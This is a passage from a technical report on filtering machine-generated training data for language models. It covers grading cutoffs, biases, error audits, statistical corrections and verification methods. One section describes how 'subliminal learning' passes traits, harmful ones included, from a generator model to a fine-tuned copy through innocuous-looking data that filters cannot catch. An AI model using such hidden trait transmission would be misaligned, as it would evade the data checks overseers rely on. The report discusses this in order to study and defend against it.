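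Despite the remaining errors, filtering substantially improved results on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. The smaller Qwen model succeeded 32.6% of the time when trained on every action and 43.4% when trained only on those that passed the filter, with a margin of error of about four points on each figure. In another comparison, training on 46,000 filtered actions produced a better model than training on all 97,000 actions from the same recordings. Success also rose on two other sets of tasks, from 14.8% to 17.2% and from 12.3% to 17.0%, but those gains were within the margins of error.

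The group then varied the cutoff. A higher cutoff normally leaves less data, so they collected 100,000 actions at each cutoff to rule out dataset size as an explanation for any difference. The table shows how often the smaller model completed WebVoyager tasks.

| Cutoff | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 40.2% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 64.2% |
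| 6 | 41.3% | 64.2% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 62.7% |

The single-attempt success rate rose from 29.7% at a cutoff of 2 to 43.3% at a cutoff of 5, with most of the gain coming by 4. Cutoffs of 6 and 8 brought no further improvement. The differences among results at cutoffs of 4 and above are within the margin of error.

Raising the threshold towards the maximum did not improve the model, and the amount of data cannot be the reason. The grading instructions may explain the result. A correct and useful action was supposed to score above 5, but no more than 6 if a better action was available. Above 6, the scale therefore mostly separated good actions from the best available ones. A mistake that o4-mini failed to notice could score 9 as easily as 6, and a higher cutoff would then keep it.

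Another possible explanation is that the highest cutoff removed some errors but also useful exploratory actions, and the two effects cancelled out. The group did not have people check the actions at each cutoff, so the error rate at 8 is unknown. Noise in the scores is a less likely explanation, because when o4-mini graded 230 actions five times each, its scores varied by only 0.81 points on average.

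The group also needed many more recordings to collect 100,000 actions at a cutoff of 8 than at 5. *AlpaGasus* did find a gain from raising its threshold from 4.0 to 4.5, but it compared datasets of very different sizes and used a score that may have rewarded detail. *STAR-1*, the safety dataset described earlier, also found that top-scoring examples worked better than an equal number of medium-scoring ones. A strict threshold can therefore help, but only if the highest scores reflect something the model needs to learn.

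### What else a filter changes

Filtering a dataset changes more than the share of wrong examples, and any of the other changes could make the resulting model better or worse.

Filtering shrinks the dataset, which usually means less training. *AlpaGasus* trained every model for the same number of passes over its data, so the full-set model received more than five times as many weight updates as the filtered one. Comparing the filtered set with a random subset of equal size controls for this difference. *WebSTAR* controls for it by fixing the number of actions at 100,000.

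Graders often give long answers higher scores, and long answers can be better training material whether or not they are correct. When Xia and colleagues chose long examples from across each pool's topics, Llama3 did better than with any of the six methods, but Qwen2 did not improve. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, found that a widely used score for instruction complexity was strongly biased towards long text. A filter built on such a score could improve a model by selecting longer text, without detecting any errors.

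The effect of length also depends on the subject. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenDataArena*, fine-tuned models on more than 120 datasets and related the results to properties of the data. The correlation between average response length and performance was 0.81 for mathematics but −0.29 for programming. A grader that favours length might therefore help with mathematics and do harm with code. (These correlations compare whole datasets. Those with long answers may also be newer or come from stronger generators, so length may not be the cause.)

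Filtering can change the mix of tasks in a dataset. The *AlpaGasus* filter removed 82% of the whole dataset but 88% of the examples that mentioned a programming language, leaving 85 of 718. The resulting model matched or beat the model trained on the full dataset on 22 of 29 skills, but showed no advantage at coding. Developers may not know the original mix. Mirza and colleagues found that coding tasks made up nearly 30% of ShareGPT, a collection of chats that earlier work had treated as general conversation. Their method sorts examples into seven types of task and keeps the proportions fixed.

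The highest-scoring examples may all resemble one another. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples into many clusters and reran four of their methods, taking each method's top scorers from every cluster. Six of the eight resulting models improved, one by 4.9 points, but all eight still scored below the average for random selection. These results suggest that random selection does well partly because it preserves the variety of the original pool.

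Hard examples tend to teach a model more, but a grader is more likely to misjudge them. When training a model to predict difficulty, Mirza and colleagues had 18 models attempt a set of problems and discarded those on which all 18 scored zero, reasoning that these problems probably contained mistakes. Some may just have been too hard for the models. A filter that discards such problems can lower the error rate but also remove the most useful examples.

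*AlpaGasus* tested models from 2023, and its results may not carry over to newer ones. *OpenDataArena* ranked datasets by how much they helped each of two generations of Qwen. The two rankings were very similar for mathematics, with a correlation of 0.90. For general instructions the correlation was −0.32, so datasets that worked well for the older model tended to work less well for the newer one.

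If one model both filters the data and evaluates the result, its preferences count twice. A grader that gives high scores to bulleted lists will keep examples that contain them, then score the trained model higher for writing them. Using two models from the same company only partly avoids this. *HoneyBee* used a better arrangement, in which Claude filtered the data and GPT-4 judged the models trained with and without the filter. In *WebSTAR*, GPT-4o both chose the successful recordings and judged the finished agents. This should not affect the cutoff test much, since every model in it learned from recordings that GPT-4o had approved.

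### What models learn from wrong examples

Filtering for correctness matters only if wrong examples do harm, and in one early experiment they did not. In *Ada-Instruct* (Cui and Wang, 2023), a fine-tuned open model wrote programming tasks, and ChatGPT wrote the solutions and test cases. Only 46.9% of the solutions passed the tests. Cui and Wang trained models on random samples of either all the data or only the passing solutions, at several dataset sizes. The two kinds of data worked about equally well on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems.

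A model may still learn a lot from a failing program, since most of the program's lines can be right and its general approach sound. Some of the failing solutions may also have been correct, because machine-made tests can be wrong, as the X-Coder audit found.

A model has less to learn from a wrong fact. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) trained a small Mistral model to advise students who want to study abroad. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote all 2,676 training conversations. They all passed checks for format and duplicates, but the pipeline did not check their facts.

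Hosen compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 50 new questions. In a blind comparison, a Claude model rated the original's answer better on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's better on 9, with 18 ties. Average accuracy fell from 2.14 to 1.74 on a scale of 0 to 3. Hosen then checked some of the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four factual errors that the fine-tuned model had stated confidently, on questions where the original had made none.

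In one error, the fine-tuned model said that international students in Australia could join Medicare, the public health scheme, after at least six months. They are generally not eligible and must buy private cover as a condition of their visa. An answer in the training data made the same claim, but with a period of 12 months. The model had learned the false idea that living in Australia long enough makes a student eligible, rather than copying the sentence.

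The other three matches are looser. The model described how to apply for a nonexistent undergraduate medical degree at Stanford, and the training data contained similar answers about invented programmes at other universities. Hosen argues that the data was enough to explain the errors, but acknowledges that a single training run cannot rule out other causes. A stronger test would check whether the model stayed accurate on topics where its training answers were correct.

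To estimate how common such errors were, Hosen had the Claude model examine 40 random training answers, with outside sources for each disputed claim. It found clear errors in 11 of them, or 28%, and possible errors in another five, which brings the total to 40%. The sample is small and the same family of models had judged the finished adviser, so these figures are rough. (Hosen added the whole evaluation in a later revision, which also withdrew two claims made in the original paper.)

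By another measure, however, training had succeeded. The fine-tuned model's answers were closer to Gemini's reference answers than the original model's were, because the fine-tuned model had learned to imitate Gemini, including its mistakes. A developer who evaluates a model only on held-out examples from the same generator could easily miss a loss of accuracy.

### At what error rate does harm appear?

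The experiments do not agree on a safe level. The table combines the results above with two from the start of this report, *Self-Instruct* (on GPT-3) and *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (on GPT-4o).

| Experiment | Wrong or faulty examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Instruct* | 46% in a sample | Large improvement over the untrained model |
| Cui and Wang | About 53% failed their tests | About as good as training on passing solutions only |
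| He and colleagues | 48% before filtering, about 23% after | Success rose from 32.6% to 43.4% |
| Hosen | 28% to 40% in a sample | Less accurate than before training |
| *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* | 10%, deliberately wrong | Sharp fall in performance and safety |

Harm appeared with 10% wrong examples in one experiment but not with 53% in another, so the share of wrong examples does not by itself determine whether training harms a model. The model's existing ability seems to matter more, as the contrast between GPT-3 and GPT-4o suggested. Hosen's result fits this pattern, because Mistral could already answer correctly that international students in Australia need private health cover, and training on wrong answers seems to have damaged that ability. If this is right, a residual error rate that was harmless in 2023 may be too high for a stronger model today.

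The kind of error matters too. The experiments on emergent misalignment used deliberately wrong answers. *WebSTAR* offers some reassurance about a generator's ordinary mistakes, because a model improved substantially after training on data in which roughly a quarter of the actions were still bad. But a clumsy click is unlike false medical advice, so the result may not apply to errors of that kind.

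### Traits that pass through a filter

A dataset can also change a model's behaviour even when no single example in it is wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. After fine-tuning, the copy also preferred owls.

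The same thing happened with harmful traits, and when the first model wrote code or worked through problems step by step. The likely explanation is that a model's outputs carry faint statistical traces of its weights, so training a copy on those outputs pulls the copy's weights in the same direction, whatever the text is about. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message that any reader could decode.

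A grader that scores accuracy would correctly give these sequences full marks. Neither a higher threshold nor a more accurate grader would help, because the text contains no errors. The risk arises mainly when the generator is a modified version of the model being trained, such as one altered by an earlier round of fine-tuning. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a generator with a different base model, and can check for unwanted traits by testing the finished model's behaviour as well as its training data.

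## Measuring and reducing the errors that remain

People can estimate how many wrong examples a filter let through by reading a random sample of what passed, since the filter's scores do not show this number. The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for a million examples as for 20,000.

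### How many examples to read

Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen examples that passed the filter and find no errors. If 1% of the filtered examples had errors, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make that result less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper bound at about 3/n after n examples without an error.

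When an audit does find errors, the result is a range. The table gives 95% bounds for several outcomes.

| Errors found | Examples read | Plausible error rate in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | Up to 9.5% |
| 0 | 100 | Up to 3% |
| 0 | 300 | Up to 1% |
| 5 | 100 | 2% to 11% |
| 20 | 400 | 3% to 8% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4% to 7% |

Reading four times as many examples roughly halves the range. Reading 300 examples at five minutes each takes about 25 hours, which is feasible for most datasets intended for training.

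These bounds assume that readers notice every error. In the *PersonaKnob* audit, the students caught only half to two thirds of the faults. If readers notice half the errors, 300 examples without a reported error put the upper bound at 2%, not 1%. Readers should also not see the grader's score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, which biases people's labels towards it.

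A developer who rewrites the grader's prompt after an audit needs a fresh sample for the next audit, because the new prompt will probably do well on the errors it was written to fix, whether or not it does well on others.

### Why rejected examples need an audit too

In the worked example from the section on probability, the filter passed 7,800 of 10,000 examples. Suppose an audit of 300 of the passed examples finds 23 bad ones, or 7.7%. This estimates the error rate in the kept data, which matters most, but it barely narrows down what share of all the bad examples the filter caught. That share would be 79% if all 2,200 discarded examples were bad. It would be zero if they were all good, and the filter would also have thrown away nearly a quarter of the good data.

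Suppose people therefore also read 200 of the discarded examples and find that 127 are bad. The developer scales each sample up to the group it came from:

| | Passed | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad in the audit | 23 of 300 | 127 of 200 | |
| Estimated bad examples | 598 | 1,397 | 1,995 |
| Estimated good examples | 7,202 | 803 | 8,005 |

The filter discarded an estimated 1,397 of the 1,995 bad examples, a catch rate of 70%, and 803 of the 8,005 good ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. Without the scaling, the catch rate would appear to be 85%, because the filter had discarded 127 of the 150 bad examples found in the audit. That figure is too high because the audit covered a much larger share of the discarded examples than of the passed ones.

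### Planted errors

A developer can also measure the filter's catch rate on examples known to be bad. One way to make such examples is to take ones that people have confirmed as good and damage each in a known way, such as by changing a date or deleting half of the answer. If the filter rejects 90 of 100 damaged examples, its catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%.

The catch rate measured on planted errors may not hold for the generator's own mistakes. Suppose a filter catches 90% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, and wrongly rejects 10% of good examples. If 20% of the batch is bad, an estimate based on planted errors would put the share of bad examples among those accepted at 2.7%, but the true share would be 12.2%.

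Natural errors are often harder to catch than planted ones because the generator produced them as the most plausible thing to write. Planting an error means changing something, and the change may be noticeable. What a test measures also depends on who degrades the examples and how. *LM-mixup* (2025) used a small OpenAI model to write degraded versions of good examples, as training material for a different purpose. The model kept the topic but made the text less informative or its reasoning less complete. A test built this way would measure whether a grader notices thin answers, but not whether it notices false ones.

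Earlier audits provide a better set of test errors. When people find bad examples among those that passed, a developer can keep them and test each new grader on the collection. These are natural errors that the old grader missed, so it scores zero on them. The collection works best for comparing possible replacements with one another.

### Correcting the grader's count

Once a developer has measured a filter's catch rate and false rejection rate, there is a way to estimate the share of bad examples in a new batch without any further human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening, runs the filter's arithmetic backwards:

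share of bad examples = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate)

Suppose the filter from the worked example rejects 16% of a new batch. Its catch rate is 70% and its false rejection rate is 10%, so the share of bad examples is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 10%. The filter misses 30% of these, which is 3% of the batch. It passed 84% of the batch, so the residual error rate is 3/84, or about 3.6%.

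The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the false rejection rate were 12% rather than 10%, the estimate would fall from 10% to about 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the grader rejects good and bad examples at similar rates, because it divides by the difference between those rates. For a grader that rejects 30% of bad examples and 25% of good ones, each percentage point of error in the share rejected moves the estimate by 20 points.

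Published attempts show where it works and where it breaks:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether review items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The study measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and then corrected its counts over 65,704 pairs. The model was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which is accurate enough for the correction to be stable.
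- In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the two error rates for a set of film recommendations rested on three labels. Three of the four corrected figures came out below zero.
- *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. With nothing flagged, the formula cannot give a figure above zero, whatever the error rates are.

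The last case matters most for filters that give nearly everything full marks. A correction can rescale a signal, but it cannot create one.

### Many scores and a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two ingredients, a large set of grader scores and a small set of human labels, but does not need the catch rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as one short formula, which for a filter becomes:

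share of bad examples = share the grader rejects in the whole batch − (share it rejects in the audit sample − share people find bad there)

Suppose a grader rejects 22% of a batch of 10,000 examples. People read a random 200 of them and find 41 bad ones (20.5%), while the grader rejected 46 of the same 200 (23%). The grader's figure was 2.5 points too high in the sample, so the estimated share of bad examples in the whole batch is 22 − 2.5 = 19.5%.

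The audit alone would have given 20.5%. The method lowers this because the grader's figures suggest that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of bad examples than the batch. A refined version, PPI++, makes only part of this adjustment, and a smaller part when the grader is less accurate.

Chen and colleagues prove that the basic method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same random sample. If the developer wants to know the share of bad examples to within five percentage points and has plenty of graded examples, the paper's formulas give these figures for the filter in the worked example.

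| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human audit alone | About 250 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | About 490 |
| Prediction-powered inference | About 215 |
| PPI++ | About 160 |

For a single batch, the Rogan-Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the grader, but the developer can reuse the measured rates on later batches. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the correction also stays unbiased when the new batch differs from the labelled one, whereas prediction-powered inference can give wrong estimates. That holds only while the grader's two error rates stay the same, and they may not. For example, the catch rate of Harris and colleagues' filter seems to have fallen when they switched to a better generator.

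PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed, and the reduction is larger when the grader agrees more closely with human judgment. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 predict which of two answers people preferred, and it was right in 68% of 39,716 cases. If people chose each side about equally often, a grader this accurate would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 13%. Most versions of the method also require a sample chosen without regard to earlier results, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent versions that relax this requirement.

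If every example that passed the filter has the same top score, prediction-powered inference gives exactly the same estimate as the human audit alone, so the developer still has to pay for all the human labels.

Both methods estimate a rate but don't identify which examples are bad. In the study of recommendations, a grader made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only four points off. That is tolerable in a statistic, but a filter that relied on the same grades would wrongly keep or drop 24 examples.

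### Reading the grader's probabilities

The score a grader prints leaves out some of the information the model computed. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this information a developer can recover. They first had 12 graders score pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time, and compared the scores with GPT-4's choice of the better response in each pair.

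Ties were common. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs, gave both the same score in 42.5%, and scored the worse one higher in 7.4%. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69% of the time. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced Llama's ties to 27.1%, but while correct orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points, wrong ones also rose by 4.3.

The group then tried three replacements for the printed score:

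1. **Weighted scores.** This is the probability-weighted average that the Apertus team used. It can separate two answers that would both get a printed 5.
2. **The probability of "yes".** The prompt asks whether the response is good, and the score is the probability the model assigns to that word.
3. **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts quality from the grader's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. It has to be trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

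The table shows how often each method ranked the better of two responses first, averaged over ten benchmarks. The group broke ties in the printed scores at random.

| Grader | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | Not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
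| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighted scores gained four to six points on three of the graders and lost ten on Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained for grading, could not follow the new prompts, though a probe still found useful information in its activations. A developer therefore has to test the method on the grader they plan to use.

Weighting mainly improves ranking. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted scores matched absolute ratings by people or GPT-4 no better than printed scores did. For Llama, the average correlation was 0.60 with weighting and 0.61 without. Weighting should therefore help more with choosing the best of several answers than with applying a fixed threshold. It also cannot help with a false statement that the grader would itself have made, because the grader will put nearly all of its probability on a 5.

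Reading the probabilities takes no extra calls, and it can help when scores are hard to extract from written verdicts. *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet* (2025) reports that a program failed to extract a score from about 20% of a Llama grader's written verdicts. The dataset's developers switched to reading the probabilities of the five possible scores. Probes are harder to use because they require training pairs and access to the grader's activations.

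### Pairs and checklists

Showing the grader two responses side by side also reduces ties, since it has to look for a difference. This suits pipelines that write several answers to each instruction, but it is a poor way to decide what to discard, because the preferred answer may also be wrong. Comparing unrelated examples does not scale, because 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs. Graders can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no ranking. As earlier sections described, the order of the responses affects their choices, and they show more self-preference when choosing between two answers.

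A checklist replaces the overall score with several narrow yes/no questions. For the earlier question about boiling water, these might be whether the answer gives 100 °C, whether it explains that air pressure falls with height, and whether it contains any figure without a source. The grader's replies show what is wrong with the answer, and a person can check them quickly.

Someone has to write the questions, though, and they need to know the answer to write the first of these. A checklist general enough for any instruction can include only a question about whether the facts are right, which the grader must still judge without help. A checklist also finds only the faults it lists. Even with specific questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted about a tenth of the missing points in Zhu's experiment with science answers. Checklists seem most useful for incomplete answers, because a grader forming a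 general impression can easily overlook a missing part unless the prompt names it.

### DS2: correcting scores by comparing neighbours

In 2024, Pang and colleagues tried to correct a grader's scores without human labels. Their method, DS2, is based on the assumption that very similar examples deserve the same score, so if a grader gives them different scores, at least one must be wrong.

A simplified case shows how disagreement reveals the error rate. Suppose a grader only accepts or rejects, and its verdict is wrong 10% of the time at random. Three similar examples that deserve the same verdict will all receive the same one with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. A developer who observes that 73% of such trios are unanimous can work backwards to an error rate of 10%. DS2 does this with six possible scores:

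1. A grader scores every example from 0 to 5.
2. A second model turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The program finds each example's two nearest neighbours.
3. From how often neighbours get each combination of scores, the program estimates a table of probabilities, such as the chance that an example that deserves a 3 receives a 5.
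4. Bayes' rule turns this table into an estimate of how many of the 5s are wrong, and likewise for every other score. The program takes that many examples, starting with those that disagree most with their neighbours, and gives them the score their neighbours suggest. A further adjustment stops it from dragging too many high scores down to 3, the commonest score.
5. The program selects the examples with the highest corrected scores, and among equals prefers unusual ones.

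Pang and colleagues used DS2 to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. Training on the whole pool gave an average score of 57.7 over five benchmarks, and random selection gave 57.4.

| Grader | DS2 without correction | DS2 with correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |

Most of the advantage over random selection was there before the correction, which added between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Random draws in Xia and colleagues' experiments differed by about two points, so a gain this small could be chance, though seeing it with all three graders makes that less likely.

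DS2 assumes that examples with similar embeddings deserve similar scores, which fails when a small change in wording makes an answer wrong. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level" and "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level" have almost the same embedding but deserve very different scores. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it does limited damage because their scores also cover rarity and informativeness. The method also requires a grader's errors to be independent from one neighbour to the next. If the grader overrates every answer on some topic, the neighbours' scores all agree and DS2 leaves them unchanged.

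### Repairing examples instead of discarding them

Some low-scoring examples contain useful material. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, started with the same five source datasets as DS2 and selected 123,786 examples with DS2-corrected scores of 0, 1 or 2. GPT-4o-mini then merged groups of these into new examples. After each attempt, it checked whether the new text covered the key terms, whether the question was clear and had enough context, and whether there was a direct answer. Each failed check triggered a prewritten repair instruction. After three attempts, the pipeline kept the version with the fewest failures, even if some remained.

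Models trained on the resulting 54,888 examples did better on average than models trained on the low-scoring originals. They also did better than models trained on all the data, by margins that ranged from slight to clear.

| Model | Low-scoring originals | High-scoring originals | All 300,932 | Rebuilt examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.7 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
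| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 69.3 |

The Llama result is fragile. Without TruthfulQA, one of its five benchmarks, training on everything scores higher (60.8 compared with 59.9).

A human audit was much less favourable. Of 30 randomly chosen rebuilt examples, 28 had a clear question, but only 18 had an answer that was consistent and faithful to the sources, and only 14 met all five of the audit's criteria. With so small a sample, the true share meeting all five could be anywhere from 30% to 64%. In another example, which the group had earlier presented as a success, GPT-4o-mini had merged facts about La Paz, Bolivia, with a question about whether chives look like grass, producing a question about an invented botany conference there. The checklist items concerned coverage, clarity and completeness, and fluent but invented text can satisfy all three.

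The work also shows that quality scores can fail to distinguish between examples. For comparison, Yang and colleagues tried DEITA, an older selection method with its own trained quality scorer. The scorer gave a 3 to every single-turn example (one instruction and one response), so it could not separate good from bad among these. They also graded the low-scoring pool with GPT-4o-mini, following *AlpaGasus*, and 55,530 examples received the highest score. This was more than they needed, so they chose among them at random.

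If all 55,530 came from the low-scoring pool, as the description implies, then about 45% of the examples that DS2 had scored in the bottom half of the scale got full marks from the *AlpaGasus* prompt, using the same model. The likely reason is that the DS2 prompt scores rarity, complexity and informativeness, while *AlpaGasus* scores accuracy, so many of the "low-quality" examples were probably correct but plain.

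Rebuilding cost about half a cent per example in GPT-4o-mini fees, or roughly $270 in total. The audit suggests that a developer should also budget for a second filter, ideally one that compares each new example with its sources.

### Asking many models

The remaining methods look for evidence beyond one grader's opinion. A natural step is to ask more models, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, did so on a large scale. They used a published collection of 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models. Three reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, had scored every answer. Three measures describe each instruction:

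- Difficulty is the average score of the 19 answers with the sign reversed, so an instruction that most models answer badly counts as difficult.
- Separability is the variance of the scores. It is high when some models do well and others badly.
- Stability is high when larger models in a family score better than smaller ones, as one would expect.

The method combines the three, picks the top instructions from each of ten topic clusters, and pairs each instruction with its highest-scoring answer.

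A small Llama model trained on the selection scored 7.10 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. It scored 6.36 after training on a random selection and 6.39 with the best earlier method. Results for Qwen were less consistent, and one version scored 7.14 before training and 7.13 after. A language model judged all these answers.

None of this tests whether an answer is correct. If all 19 models do badly on an instruction, it may be difficult, or it may be ambiguous or rest on a false assumption, and the difficulty measure favours it either way. The three reward models are also not independent. Two are built on Llama and two come from the same developer, so they probably share some of the errors that earlier sections found graders have in common. Running the method from scratch would require 1.9 million answers and 5.7 million scores.

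### Comparing answers with a source

The pipeline for *Sage-Med* (2026), a medical model, scored each example's overall quality and separately checked whether its content was correct according to the available text, image or reference. Most examples needed a quality score of at least 3, which meant usable but with minor defects. About 69.6 million of 87.4 million candidates passed all the stages.

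Grading factual accuracy separately from writing quality prevents good prose from compensating for a wrong fact. Checking a response against a source document still misses errors copied from the source, and it can't settle claims the source doesn't cover. It also makes each grading prompt longer because the document must be included, and many instructions have no source document.

### Agreement among repeated solutions

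When a question has a short, definite answer, a developer can have a model solve it several times and check whether the results agree. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), the most common result also had to match the generator's answer. The generator reasoned step by step while writing each question and a proposed answer. The model then solved the question several times without seeing that answer, and the pipeline discarded the question if the two didn't match.

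Suppose the generator's answer is 12, but 10 of 16 later attempts give 15. This filter discards the question because the two answers differ, so at least one must be wrong. A filter that required only a majority among the attempts would keep the question, with 15 as its answer.

The group generated 5,000 questions with Qwen3-4B and used them to train the base version of that model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics and science tests.

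| Filter | Questions left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| At least half of the solutions agree | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| A reward model's scores | 2,419 | 56.2% |
| The commonest solution matches the generator's answer | 2,926 | 57.2% |

Discarding 41% of the questions raised accuracy by 4.2 points, and a larger set of 10,000 filtered questions brought it to 58.7%. The advantage over the reward model is only one point, so the choice between those two filters may matter less than whether the questions are filtered at all.

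Agreement between solutions does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The risk is greater here because one model wrote the questions, supplied the answers and solved the questions again. Like the GPT-5 check in the X-Coder pipeline, the filter also removes sound questions that are too hard for the model. Each question requires several full solutions instead of one short verdict. The method does not work for open-ended requests, because two good letters of apology will not match. For those, Yu and colleagues used reward-model scores, which improved the average result only from 53.9 to 54.7.

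### Running code

Running code against tests is the strongest of these checks where it applies, because the result does not depend on how convincing the code looks to a grader. It takes little effort once the tests exist, but the developer needs an isolated environment where faulty or harmful programs can do no damage.

The tests are the weak point, and for a newly invented task they usually come from models too. The X-Coder audit found that wrong solutions can still pass. Tests also cover only the inputs someone thought of, and they do not check the explanation around the code, so a response can contain a working program and a false account of why it works.
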